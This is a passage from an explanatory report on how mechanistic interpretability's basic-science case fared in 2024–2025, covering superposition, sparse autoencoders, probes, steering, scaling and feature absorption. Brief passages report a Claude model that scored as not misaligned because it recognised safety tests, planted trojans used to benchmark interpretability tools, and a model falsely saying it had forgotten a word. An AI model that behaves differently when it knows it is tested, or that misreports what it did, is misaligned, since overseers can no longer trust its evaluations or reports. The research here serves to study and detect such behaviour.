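# How the Basic-Science Case for Interpretability Fared in the Evidence of 2024–2025

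## What the basic-science case claimed and how it can be tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs through layers of simple arithmetic. An automatic training procedure sets the numbers that govern this arithmetic, called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Its developers can look up any weight but usually cannot explain why the model gave one answer rather than another.

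Interpretability research began with image-recognition networks and later moved to language models. It grew quickly in 2022, especially among people worried about AI safety, who wanted to check models by more than their behavior in tests. In 2022 and 2023, critics objected that the field had produced few useful tools. Defenders replied with the basic-science case, which holds that interpretability is a young basic science, that people should judge it first by the understanding it gains, and that practical uses will follow. There was little evidence either way at the time, but there is much more now, most of it from 2024 and 2025.

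### Activations, features and superposition

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activation, and passes it to the next layer. In many layers, each number belongs to one neuron, a unit of the network. A layer with 512 neurons produces 512 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a 512-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input or of the model's state that researchers think the network represents, such as "this text is in Korean". They usually expect a feature to be a direction in that space, and the further the activation reaches along that direction, the more strongly the property is present.

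Some neurons appear to represent a single feature, which is convenient for interpretation, but others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes both kinds in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Some of its neurons fire for curves at one particular angle, while another fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, although cats and cars have nothing in common that could explain it. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a polysemantic neuron in a language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons make a network hard to read because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

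Olah and colleagues also saw a hint of the cause. One layer of InceptionV1 had a clean car detector, which responded to windows above and wheels below, but the next layer spread the car signal over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. They named this superposition. The superposition hypothesis is that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap, though later work on the readability of single neurons has challenged it.

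A small example shows how that is possible. Suppose a layer has only two numbers in which to store three features, and gives them directions 120 degrees apart (0.87 is a rounded value):

d₁ = (1, 0)

d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If feature 2 is active at strength 1 and the other two are absent, the activation is (−0.5, 0.87). We read a feature back by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction, which means multiplying the two position by position and adding the results. This gives −0.5 for feature 1, 1 for feature 2 and −0.5 for feature 3. Networks very often then apply an operation called ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Here it changes the readings to 0, 1 and 0, which match the original strengths.

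The readings are wrong when features are active together. With features 1 and 2 both at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features appear at half strength. With all three active at strength 1, the directions cancel to (0, 0) and every reading is 0. The scheme is therefore useful only if features are sparse, meaning rarely active. If each feature is active on one input in twenty, independently of the others, two or more coincide on about 0.7% of inputs, compared with half of all inputs if each is active half the time. The example also explains polysemantic neurons, because the first of the two numbers changes with all three features and the second with two of them, so neither represents a single feature.

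Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that ordinary training arrives at arrangements like this one. They had small networks squeeze a long list x of made-up features into a shorter list h and then rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Without the ReLU, a network with room for five features kept the five most important and dropped the rest. Adding the ReLU let it keep more than five when features were rarely active. It arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, or at the corners of triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra, which kept the overlaps small. Interference could be much milder in real layers than in the triangle, because spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for enormous numbers of nearly perpendicular directions. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that they had used toy models and synthetic data, and that it was very unclear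 what would carry over to real networks. When the field began to organise its work around superposition, it therefore had a demonstration in toy models and a plausible hypothesis about language models.

### Sparse autoencoders

One remedy would be to train models that have no superposition. Bricken and colleagues tried this and gave it up because training can make a neuron polysemantic even without superposition. In a simple example, a model has one neuron that either fires or does not, and each input contains exactly one of four equally likely features, A to D, each of which predicts a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model is certain of the next word a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three. Its average loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for either A or B, the model always has to guess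 between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the lower loss, so the neuron becomes polysemantic.

They turned to the alternative of leaving the model as it is and looking for the hidden directions afterwards. For this they used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item is called a latent, and the hope is that each latent corresponds to one feature.

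The first half of an SAE is the encoder. It takes an activation x, subtracts an offset b, multiplies the result by a matrix E, adds another offset c, and sets negative values to zero:

f(x) = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

The output f(x) is the sparse code. It usually has many more entries than x, one for each latent, and on any given input nearly all of them should be zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation. Every latent i has its own direction dᵢ, and the decoder adds the directions together, each in proportion to its entry in the code:

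x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

Training adjusts the matrix, the offsets and the directions so as to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large number of activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₙ(x))

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much accuracy the autoencoder gives up for a sparser code. The directions all have length one because otherwise training could lower the penalty without making the code sparser, by shrinking the code's values and lengthening the directions to match.

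The triangle shows why the penalty is necessary. Feature 2 alone, with the code (0, 1, 0), produces the activation (−0.5, 0.87). But because the three directions sum to zero, the code (1, 2, 1) reconstructs exactly the same activation, as do infinitely many others. These codes all have the same reconstruction error, but the penalty is λ for (0, 1, 0) and 4λ for (1, 2, 1). An SAE thus depends on the assumption that the true description of an activation is sparse, and the loss does not test whether this is true.

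Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. The dictionaries ranged from 512 latents to 131,072, and the team examined one with 4,096 in detail. They wanted people to be able to say when a latent is active, its effects on later computation to fit that description, and the latents together to account for a good part of what the layer does. The loss measures none of these directly. The team looked for a single metric to judge whether an autoencoder was working, but had not found a satisfactory one.

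### Linear probes and steering

A linear probe is a much simpler tool. A researcher collects texts, labels each one according to whether it has some chosen property, say whether it is a harmful request, and records the model's activations on them. The researcher then fits a list of weights w and an offset a so that

p = σ(w·x + a), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

comes out close to 1 for texts that have the property and close to 0 for the others. The usual loss for one text with label y (1 or 0) is −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p), which grows as the probe becomes confidently wrong.

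A probe is supervised. It learns from labelled examples, so it can detect only what somebody has already thought to label. An SAE is unsupervised, which means that it learns from activations alone and people work out afterwards what its latents mean. Much of the hope for SAEs lay in that difference, because the dangerous property in a future model may be one that nobody has thought to label. Where labels are available, the probe is the natural baseline, the simpler method that a new method must beat to show that it adds something.

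Probes have a known weakness as evidence about mechanism because they can detect a feature in a layer that doesn't represent it. Chris Olah, who led the work on *Zoom In* at OpenAI and continued it at the AI company Anthropic, gave an example in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). An image network has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes in a layer before the one with its dog-head detector. A probe on the earlier layer can combine those to identify dogs with high accuracy, which could lead a researcher to conclude that the layer has a dog detector even if it doesn't.

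Steering means changing an activation while the model runs, in order to change what the model does:

x′ = x + αv

Here v is a direction and α sets how far to push along it; a negative α subtracts. A common way to get v is to subtract the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another set that differs in one respect. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on one research group's later change of course, includes an example from Anthropic. A version of the company's Claude Sonnet model had scored as 0% misaligned in safety tests because it could recognise them as tests. Staff found the difference between the model's activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and its activations on prompts about talking to a real user. They subtracted that difference and could then continue testing. The direction of an SAE latent can also serve as v, which requires no contrasting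 prompts, but somebody must first have found the right latent.

### The criticism

The most sustained criticism came from Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had co-written a 2022 survey of over 300 works on the inner structure of networks. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of twelve posts that began on 9 February, Casper (2023) argued that interpretability research was not very productive and might well stay that way. He wrote that safety was fundamentally an engineering problem and that engineers working on real systems hardly used interpretability tools.

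Casper had several explanations. Researchers led their papers with the most attractive examples and seldom said how they had chosen them. They studied toy tasks that a person could have solved with a short program, whereas people use neural networks for tasks that nobody can program by hand. Explaining a network also took too much expert labour to be practical for large models, and researchers rarely compared their methods with alternatives. Casper wanted them to test the methods on practical tasks, such as predicting how a model will handle unusual inputs or changing its behaviour with a planned edit. He and his colleagues had built one such test. They planted trojans, hidden triggers that cause a chosen misbehaviour, in networks and measured how often nine tools helped people identify the trigger in multiple-choice questions. Even the better tools succeeded less than half the time on average.

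He wanted exploration to continue. In an interview with Filan (2023), he asked for a mix of basic science and work relevant to engineering, and in the posts he complained that toy problems took up most of the effort.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, went further that August. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, had listed twenty ways the field might make AI safer, and Segerie rejected most of them. Segerie's general objection was that anything one wants to do with interpretability can probably be done better without it. If a company announced that it had caught a model deceiving people, Segerie expected that the company would have caught it through ordinary prompting. Segerie also argued that researchers tended to use interpretability to explain surprising behaviours only after noticing them from the outside.

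The post's sharpest argument was against enumerative safety, the idea of listing every feature in a model and checking the list for dangerous ones. Segerie argued that a feature that responds to guns may belong to a dangerous system or to one that detects dangerous guns, and you can't tell which by inspecting the feature. The properties people fear, such as skill at hacking or a model's awareness of its own situation, are abilities of the whole system, so on this view even a complete dictionary of features could leave open whether the model is safe. No improvement in SAEs would answer this objection to their use, which matters for how one reads later results.

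### The reply

Part of the reply predates the criticism. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues compared interpretability to the fields that the historian Thomas Kuhn described as lacking a paradigm. Interpretability researchers did not agree on what they were studying, which methods to use, or how to tell good work from bad. Some wanted benchmarks and others wanted user studies. *Zoom In* proposed the standards of natural science instead: study the network as a biologist studies an organism, and make falsifiable claims about small parts of it. It made three deliberately bold claims: that features are the fundamental units of networks, that features connect through weights into circuits that people can understand, and that similar features and circuits recur in different networks. It also noted that one of the three claims with which Theodor Schwann launched cell theory in 1839 was badly wrong.

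*Interpretability Dreams*, from May 2023, turned this attitude into a research plan that began with solving superposition. Olah wanted to start at this low level for the reason the dog example illustrates. Anyone who begins with a question about the whole model will find evidence for almost any reasonable guess, because so much inside the model correlates with it. Researchers can settle claims about small circuits and could then check larger claims against them, much as mathematicians can fall back on axioms without working from them every day. Olah hoped to build on this foundation by finding families of related features, structures on the scale of organs, and links between circuits and the large-scale regularities of training.

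Safety was the plan's final goal. Elhage and colleagues had argued that someone who can list all of a model's features can begin to make statements about everything the model might do, for instance that no feature related to deception takes part in a given circuit. This is enumerative safety, or a more cautious version of it, so Segerie's objection applies to the goal as well as to the steps leading there. Olah called the plan speculative and saw a significant chance that it would not work. He also thought that in such a young field, researchers would find more by following their curiosity than by reasoning backwards from safety goals.

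Others made the argument in reply to Segerie. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, commented that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy on practical grounds. Segerie answered that this proves too much. That is a good objection, because electricity and astronomy are examples that were chosen because they succeeded, and supporters of a research programme that was making no progress could have cited them just as well. In a public debate that September, *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* (2023), Lucius Bushnaq of the safety organisation Apollo Research accepted nearly everything the critics said about the present. He thought most published interpretability was bad and of basically no practical use, but that this was normal for a new science, and he compared it to early quantum mechanics.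 A sceptic in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an exchange from late 2023, similarly said that current work was far from useful but that it is hard to be confident that a new field will fail.

By 2023, the two camps more or less agreed on the state of the tools but disagreed about what could be predicted from it, a disagreement that has lasted. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) still reported reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal, and restated the case for the research by arguing that AI needs scientific theories.

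### Four claims and what would count as evidence

This report divides the basic-science case into four claims because an experiment that weakens one may not affect another. None of the case's defenders laid it out as a list.

The claim about units is that networks have natural parts and that researchers can find them. Olah and colleagues asserted this outright in 2020. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Bushnaq offered a general reason to expect some such structure. A network with more weights than training examples has room to memorise them all, yet trained networks do well on new data, so the algorithm they learn must be much shorter than the list of weights. Segerie thought this among the best arguments for the field, but replied that humans might not be able to understand even a short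 description. The argument also leaves open what the units are, and Bushnaq himself doubted that they were neurons. Evidence for the claim would be SAEs that find the same latents when retrained from a different starting point or on a different model, and latents whose manipulation has the effect that their descriptions predict. Dictionaries that change between runs would count against it, as would latents that look just as meaningful when the SAE is trained on a network with random weights.

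The scaling claim is that methods developed on small networks will work on large ones with a manageable amount of resources. Olah admitted that it had often been unclear how to get there. Elhage and colleagues had raised the concern that language models contain information about people who appear in fewer than one in a million tokens, the word fragments in which models read text. A dictionary with a place for every such feature would have to be vast, and it would need a vast amount of text to learn from. Olah hoped that features would fall into families, so that nobody had to study them one at a time, or failing that, that AI systems would study them. The claim can be tested by measuring what share of a model's behaviour the dictionary accounts for, and whether that share holds up or falls as models grow. Finding a few readable latents in a large model would be weak evidence, since a big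 enough dictionary is bound to contain some.

The claim about mechanism is that researchers can explain how the parts combine to produce a behaviour and can check the explanation by experiment. Under the test in *Zoom In*, anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. To count as a success, the prediction should be made in advance, on inputs not chosen for convenience. An explanation would fail if it broke down on new inputs or left much of the behaviour unaccounted for, and it would be in doubt if a rival explanation passed the same tests. The record in 2023 was thin, even by a defender's account. The best-known circuit in a language model concerns how the small model GPT-2 finishes a sentence with "Mary" and not "John". Segerie called the description of this circuit huge and still incomplete, and Bushnaq did not defend it. The only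 explanation Bushnaq could think of that was probably right was Nanda's account of a tiny network that does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

That leaves usefulness, the claim that understanding will yield tools that simpler methods cannot match. In *EIS XIII* (2024), Casper judged an Anthropic paper against ten predictions he had written down before it appeared. The predictions distinguish a proof of concept on a useful kind of task from finding and removing a harmful behaviour as well as existing methods do. The fair test compares the new tool with a carefully built baseline on a downstream task, one that can be stated without mentioning interpretability. A win would support more than usefulness, because according to *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, solving a problem that no one else can solve, even a toy problem, is evidence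 that the insight behind the solution is real. A draw with a linear probe would count against SAEs for detecting properties that people can label, but would be weak evidence about their value in searching for properties that nobody has labelled.

Some defenders distrust such tests. An essay in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread warns that young fields do not yet know which summary statistics to use, and that numbers can hide the structure researchers are trying to see. This is a fair caution about any single benchmark, but rejecting comparisons in general would leave the claim about usefulness with no content. The caution also does not apply to the claim about mechanism, whose own proponents wanted it judged by falsifiable predictions.

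*Zoom In* and *Interpretability Dreams* set no deadline for any of this, and Ngo and Bushnaq named no year. Bushnaq came closest, saying he saw no particular reason why good interpretability should take very long. The only timescale in *Zoom In* that resembles a forecast is historical. Olah and colleagues recalled that microscopes languished for about fifty years before Robert Hooke's drawings made them a scientific instrument. Without a date, the promise of later uses cannot be refuted by any number of disappointing years, and the critics' complaint about this was fair. Olah's proposed order of work partly makes up for the missing date. He put superposition first and made the rest depend on it, so once researchers had trained SAEs on large models in 2024, it became possible to ask whether the next steps were following.

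## Scaling sparse autoencoders to large models

Bricken and colleagues had found readable latents in a model with one layer and 512 neurons. In late 2023 nobody knew whether the method would work on the models that people use. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) recalled worries from that time that the engineering might prove impractical, or that large models might differ in some way that made the method fail. In either case, SAEs would have been of little use for safety. Within a year Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all trained SAEs on much larger models.

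### Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released that March. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output and from which later layers read. It has fewer dimensions than the lists of neuron activations, so training takes less compute, and it contains features that several earlier layers have computed jointly. They chose the middle of the model because they expected to find abstract features there.

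The three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On an average token, fewer than 300 latents were active, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Dead latents, which never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, made up 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest. Going from 4 million to 34 million latents therefore raised the number of live ones only from about 2.7 million to 12 million.

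To check whether the latents meant anything, the team began with four that had obvious meanings, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for brain science. Another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, rated about a thousand activations of each latent on how well the text fitted the latent's description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The text nearly always fitted when the activation was strong, but when it was weak the text was often about something related, such as another San Francisco landmark.

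The team chose clear examples, a habit Casper had complained about, but it also drew 100 latents and 100 neurons at random. Opus wrote an explanation of each one, then used the explanation to predict its activations on other text. The predictions were significantly better for the latents, so a typical latent is easier to describe than a typical neuron. The team had more trouble measuring whether a latent fires every time its concept comes up, which matters for using a latent as an alarm.

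Ratings of this kind show what a latent responds to but not what it does. To test that, the team clamped latents, which means holding one at a chosen value while the model runs. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest observed value, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. In a less famous but more informative test, they took a latent that responded to functions that add numbers and clamped it on while Sonnet read a short program that multiplies 1 by 2. Sonnet answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. The team had described these latents from text in which they were active, then tested the descriptions on text in which they were not, so the tests checked real predictions, as the claim about units requires. But the team chose only a small number of cases, and they clamped latents at several times the highest values they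 had seen in normal use.

The team also searched for safety-relevant latents and found some for backdoors in code, scam emails, biological weapons, flattery, power-seeking and deception. In one experiment, they asked Sonnet to forget a word. Sonnet replied that it had, though a model of its type cannot do this. When they clamped a latent for internal conflict to twice its maximum activation, Sonnet gave the word and said that it could not forget.

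Templeton and colleagues pointed out that knowing about lies differs from being able to lie, and that both differ from actually lying, which concedes much of Segerie's objection to enumerative safety. They also wrote that they had not shown any of these latents to be useful for safety. In a small comparison with simpler methods, directions computed from the same few example prompts were hard to interpret and mostly failed to steer the model, but the team did not generalize this result to all probes or steering methods.

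The dictionaries were also far from complete. Sonnet can list every London borough, yet the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended on how often it appeared in the training text. In a dictionary with N live latents, a concept that appeared roughly once in N tokens had about an even chance of having one. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion live latents, and the text needed to train it probably grows in proportion. The reconstruction can still represent a concept that has no latent of its own through a combination of broader latents. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

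Even so, the team thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all of Sonnet's features. Finding them all, in every layer, would have taken much more computation than training Sonnet did, which they called untenable. Anthropic had shown that SAEs work on a large model, which is half of the scaling claim, but by its own estimate it needed much more efficient algorithms to build a complete dictionary.

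### OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4

In June 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, described a way to make training more efficient and easier to control. They started from a flaw in the usual sparsity penalty, called shrinkage. Suppose that a feature is active at strength 1 and that a latent has exactly the right direction for it. If the latent takes the value f, the loss is

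(1 − f)² + λf,

which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. The SAE therefore reports less than the true strength even when its dictionary is perfect.

Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty and used a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest values in the code and sets all the others to zero:

f(x) = TopK(E(x − b))

L = ‖x − x̂‖²

Anyone who wants 32 active latents can now set k to 32, instead of adjusting λ until the average is 32. The team also found a way to prevent most dead latents. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in their tests. They began training with each latent's encoder weights matched to its decoder direction, and they added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Their largest dictionary had 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens, and only 7% were dead. That left about 15 million live latents,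 more than Anthropic had obtained from a dictionary twice the size.

They then measured how the reconstruction error depends on the number of latents n and the number active k. For GPT-4, with the error expressed as a share of the variance, they fitted this formula:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Only the part before the plus sign depends on n. With 32 active latents and a dictionary of 16 million, that part is about 0.10 and the rest is about 0.20. Doubling the dictionary would lower the first part to about 0.09 without changing the rest. If the formula holds beyond the sizes tested, no dictionary with 32 active latents will explain more than about 80% of the variance in that layer.

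Gao and colleagues had been unsure whether such a floor should exist. They suggested that activations may contain other kinds of structure or noise that an SAE cannot capture. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and that the error falls more slowly in larger models as the dictionary grows. Both results count against the hope that the compute required would stay manageable, because developers keep building larger models.

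### Gemma Scope

Sonnet and GPT-4 are proprietary, so outside researchers could not build much on these dictionaries, and few could afford to train a comparable set. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provided SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, whose weights anyone can download. The release covered every layer of the models with 2 billion and 9 billion weights, and selected layers of the 27-billion one. It had more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity, and more than 30 million latents, many of which probably overlap. The team used over a fifth of the computation needed to train OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3.

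These SAEs use JumpReLU, which sets a latent's value to zero unless that value exceeds a threshold learned for that latent. Unlike TopK, JumpReLU lets the number of active latents vary from token to token. SAEs trained on the base version of a Gemma model worked nearly as well on the chat-tuned version as SAEs trained on the chat-tuned version itself, which saves researchers from training a new set for every variant.

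The successor, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), covers every layer of all the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion weights. To build it, the team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion weights. It includes transcoders for every layer, whereas the first Gemma Scope had a set for the 2-billion model only. Transcoders predict a layer's output from its input, which helps researchers follow a computation from one layer to the next. The release also has tools for studying chat behaviour, such as refusals and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Google DeepMind credits the first Gemma Scope with enabling research on hallucination, on secret information stored in a model and on safer training. The two releases gave researchers outside the big companies tools they could use, although the dictionaries' value on practical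 tasks is still unsettled.

### What the reconstructions leave out

Lieberum and colleagues judged their SAEs by measures that had become standard. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, so a lower value means a sparser code. For reconstruction error they used the fraction of variance unexplained,

FVU = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ mean of ‖x − x̄‖²,

where x̄ is the average activation. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an SAE that does no better than always guessing the average.

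A small error may still remove something the model needs. Researchers therefore also run the model with the reconstruction in place of the real activation and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. They call the increase the delta loss, and often convert it into a percentage:

loss recovered = (L₀ − Lₛ) ÷ (L₀ − Lₘ)

Lₘ is the loss of the intact model, Lₛ is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and L₀ is the loss when zeros replace the activation.

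Gao and colleagues warned that this percentage makes poor reconstructions look good, and an example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.00 per token, which corresponds to a probability of about 13.5% for the correct next token. Replacing the activation with zeros makes the model nearly useless and raises the loss to 12.00. Replacing it with the reconstruction gives a loss of 2.18, or a probability of about 11.3%. The SAE has therefore recovered 9.82 of the 10.00 increase in loss, or 98.2%. But developers spend heavily on small reductions in loss. If it takes ten times as much training computation to lower the loss of such a model by 0.18, using the reconstruction cancels the benefit of that tenfold increase.

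The GPT-4 results matched this example. The 16-million-latent dictionary recovered 98.2% of the loss, but when its reconstructions replaced the activations at just one layer, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computation. The second figure is more useful because it compares the damage with something people care about. A model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computation would still be capable, so the latents carry a great deal of information. However, anyone who studied GPT-4 only through this dictionary would be studying a considerably weaker model, without knowing which abilities were missing.

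Larger dictionaries should eventually recover the missing part if it consists of rare features that the SAE has not yet learned. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested this in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, mostly on Gemma Scope. They computed the error x − x̂ for about 247,000 activations and fitted a linear map to predict it from x. Surprisingly, the map predicted about half of the error. They called the remainder nonlinear error.

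Engels and colleagues found that in the middle layers of two Gemma models, the linearly predictable part of the error shrank as the dictionaries grew, but at a given sparsity the nonlinear part stayed about the same size from 16,000 latents to a million. The nonlinear part fell somewhat in the other layers they examined. They also trained new SAEs on each kind of error. The one trained on nonlinear error reconstructed its target less well, and its latents were slightly harder to explain, which suggests that nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features. A better method of choosing the latent activations for a fixed dictionary hardly reduced the nonlinear error.

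This work makes it less likely that the floor in the OpenAI formula is harmless noise. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. The model therefore uses the nonlinear part, and Engels and colleagues hypothesised that some of what it uses may not be a sparse sum of directions. The size of the nonlinear part stayed constant over a 64-fold range of dictionary sizes, but this trend may not continue. They concluded that larger dictionaries may not be the only or best way to explain more of a model's behaviour.

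### Readable latents and good scores

An SAE can achieve perfect sparsity and reconstruction without explaining anything. As an extreme case, Gao and colleagues noted that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary and one active latent at a time could assign a separate latent to every possible activation. Researchers therefore also score how well a language model can explain the latents, as Anthropic did with its random sample.

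These scores also have problems. In an earlier study, one unit fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" scored well because it covered every case where the unit fired, although it also covered many where it did not. Gao and colleagues noted that this problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their latents become more specific. They also acknowledged that many of their randomly sampled activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet have a single clear meaning. In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team judged that automated explanations add some information to L0 and loss recovered but may introduce systematic biases. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports the more basic failure described in its title. (Transformers are the type of network behind language models.)

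An SAE that reconstructs activations better is not necessarily easier to interpret. Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind used JumpReLU for Gemma Scope because it gives slightly better reconstructions at the same sparsity, but human raters found latents from JumpReLU, TopK and a third design about equally interpretable. Lieberum and colleagues wrote that the field had no consensus on how to reliably measure an SAE's quality.

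The scaling work settles the 2023 doubt about whether SAEs could scale to large models, since three companies trained them on such models and found many readable latents. It is much weaker evidence that these latents are the units the model itself uses. SAEs retrained on the same data can learn different latents, and larger dictionaries often split one latent into several narrower ones. The standard measures would not detect either effect. They also do not show whether SAEs are useful, because none of them compares an SAE with a simpler method, such as a linear probe, on a downstream task.

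In its 2024 update, the DeepMind team named scaling SAEs and doing basic science on them as its two main goals. It later judged that improving scores on the standard measures had taught it little. This was a disappointing result for work that followed the basic-science case closely, though it may reflect the weakness of those measures more than a lack of features to find in networks.

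## Whether sparse autoencoders find the model's real units

Between 2024 and 2026, researchers tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find the model's real units. They retrained SAEs from new random initializations, trained them on networks with random weights, and checked whether a latent fires every time its feature is present.

### Feature splitting and feature absorption

Larger dictionaries often divide a broad latent into narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an example in Gemma Scope, where one latent responds to tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another to those that begin with a capital "L". They did not think this was necessarily a problem, since anyone who wants a detector for the letter can find both latents and combine them.

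They also found a more serious fault, which they named feature absorption. They studied spelling because a word's first letter is easy to check. For each letter, they trained a linear probe and looked for the latent closest to it. In layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of S-words it catches, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not activate on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Instead, latent 1085 activated, which responds only to variants of the word "short".

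Latent 1085 carried the missing information. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). That is about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510, but latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly on "short", so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction. Switching it off had a far larger effect on the model's spelling of "short" than switching off any other latent. After Chanin and colleagues removed the part of latent 1085 that lay along the probe's direction, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect.

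The sparsity penalty explains why training produces this arrangement. Let p and c be orthogonal unit vectors, with p the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short". Because "short" always starts with S, the activation on that word is p + c. An SAE with one latent for p and one for c needs both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the second latent has the direction (p + c)/√2 instead, it can reconstruct the activation by itself at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the one with the lower penalty, in which the S latent is inactive on "short".

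Absorption also appeared in a toy model with four features. The SAE recovered all four when they fired independently. When one feature could fire only together with another, absorption affected that pair but not the other two.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. Their measure probably understates the problem because it counts only cases where the main latent doesn't fire at all and a single other latent dominates. This matters for safety because a latent for deception could similarly fail to fire on some deceptive texts, and a researcher who looked only at texts where it fires would never see those failures.

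### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to remove the incentive for absorption. A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries, each of which includes all the smaller ones. It must reconstruct the activation with its first m₁ latents alone, then with its first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. Apart from a small term that discourages dead latents, the loss is

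L = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²,

where x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction from the first mᵢ latents. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the S latent but has no latent for "short". On that word its squared error is 2 if the S latent stays silent and 1 if it fires at strength 1. The hole now has a cost.

Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, with five nested dictionaries of 2,048 to 65,536 latents. They compared them with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents per token across a batch instead of the number on each token. With 40 latents active on average, the absorption rate on the spelling task was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE typically needed one latent per letter, while BatchTopK needed three. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK,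 and took about 50% longer to train.

They concluded that absorption comes from a short-sighted training objective and is not a fundamental limit of SAEs. The spelling results support this, at least for simple hierarchies like letters and words. The results also show that researchers had been too quick to assume absorption was permanent.

### Complete and atomic units

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary could be complete and still not consist of the model's real units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) called a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning its members do not break down into smaller units. They devised one test for completeness and another for atomicity.

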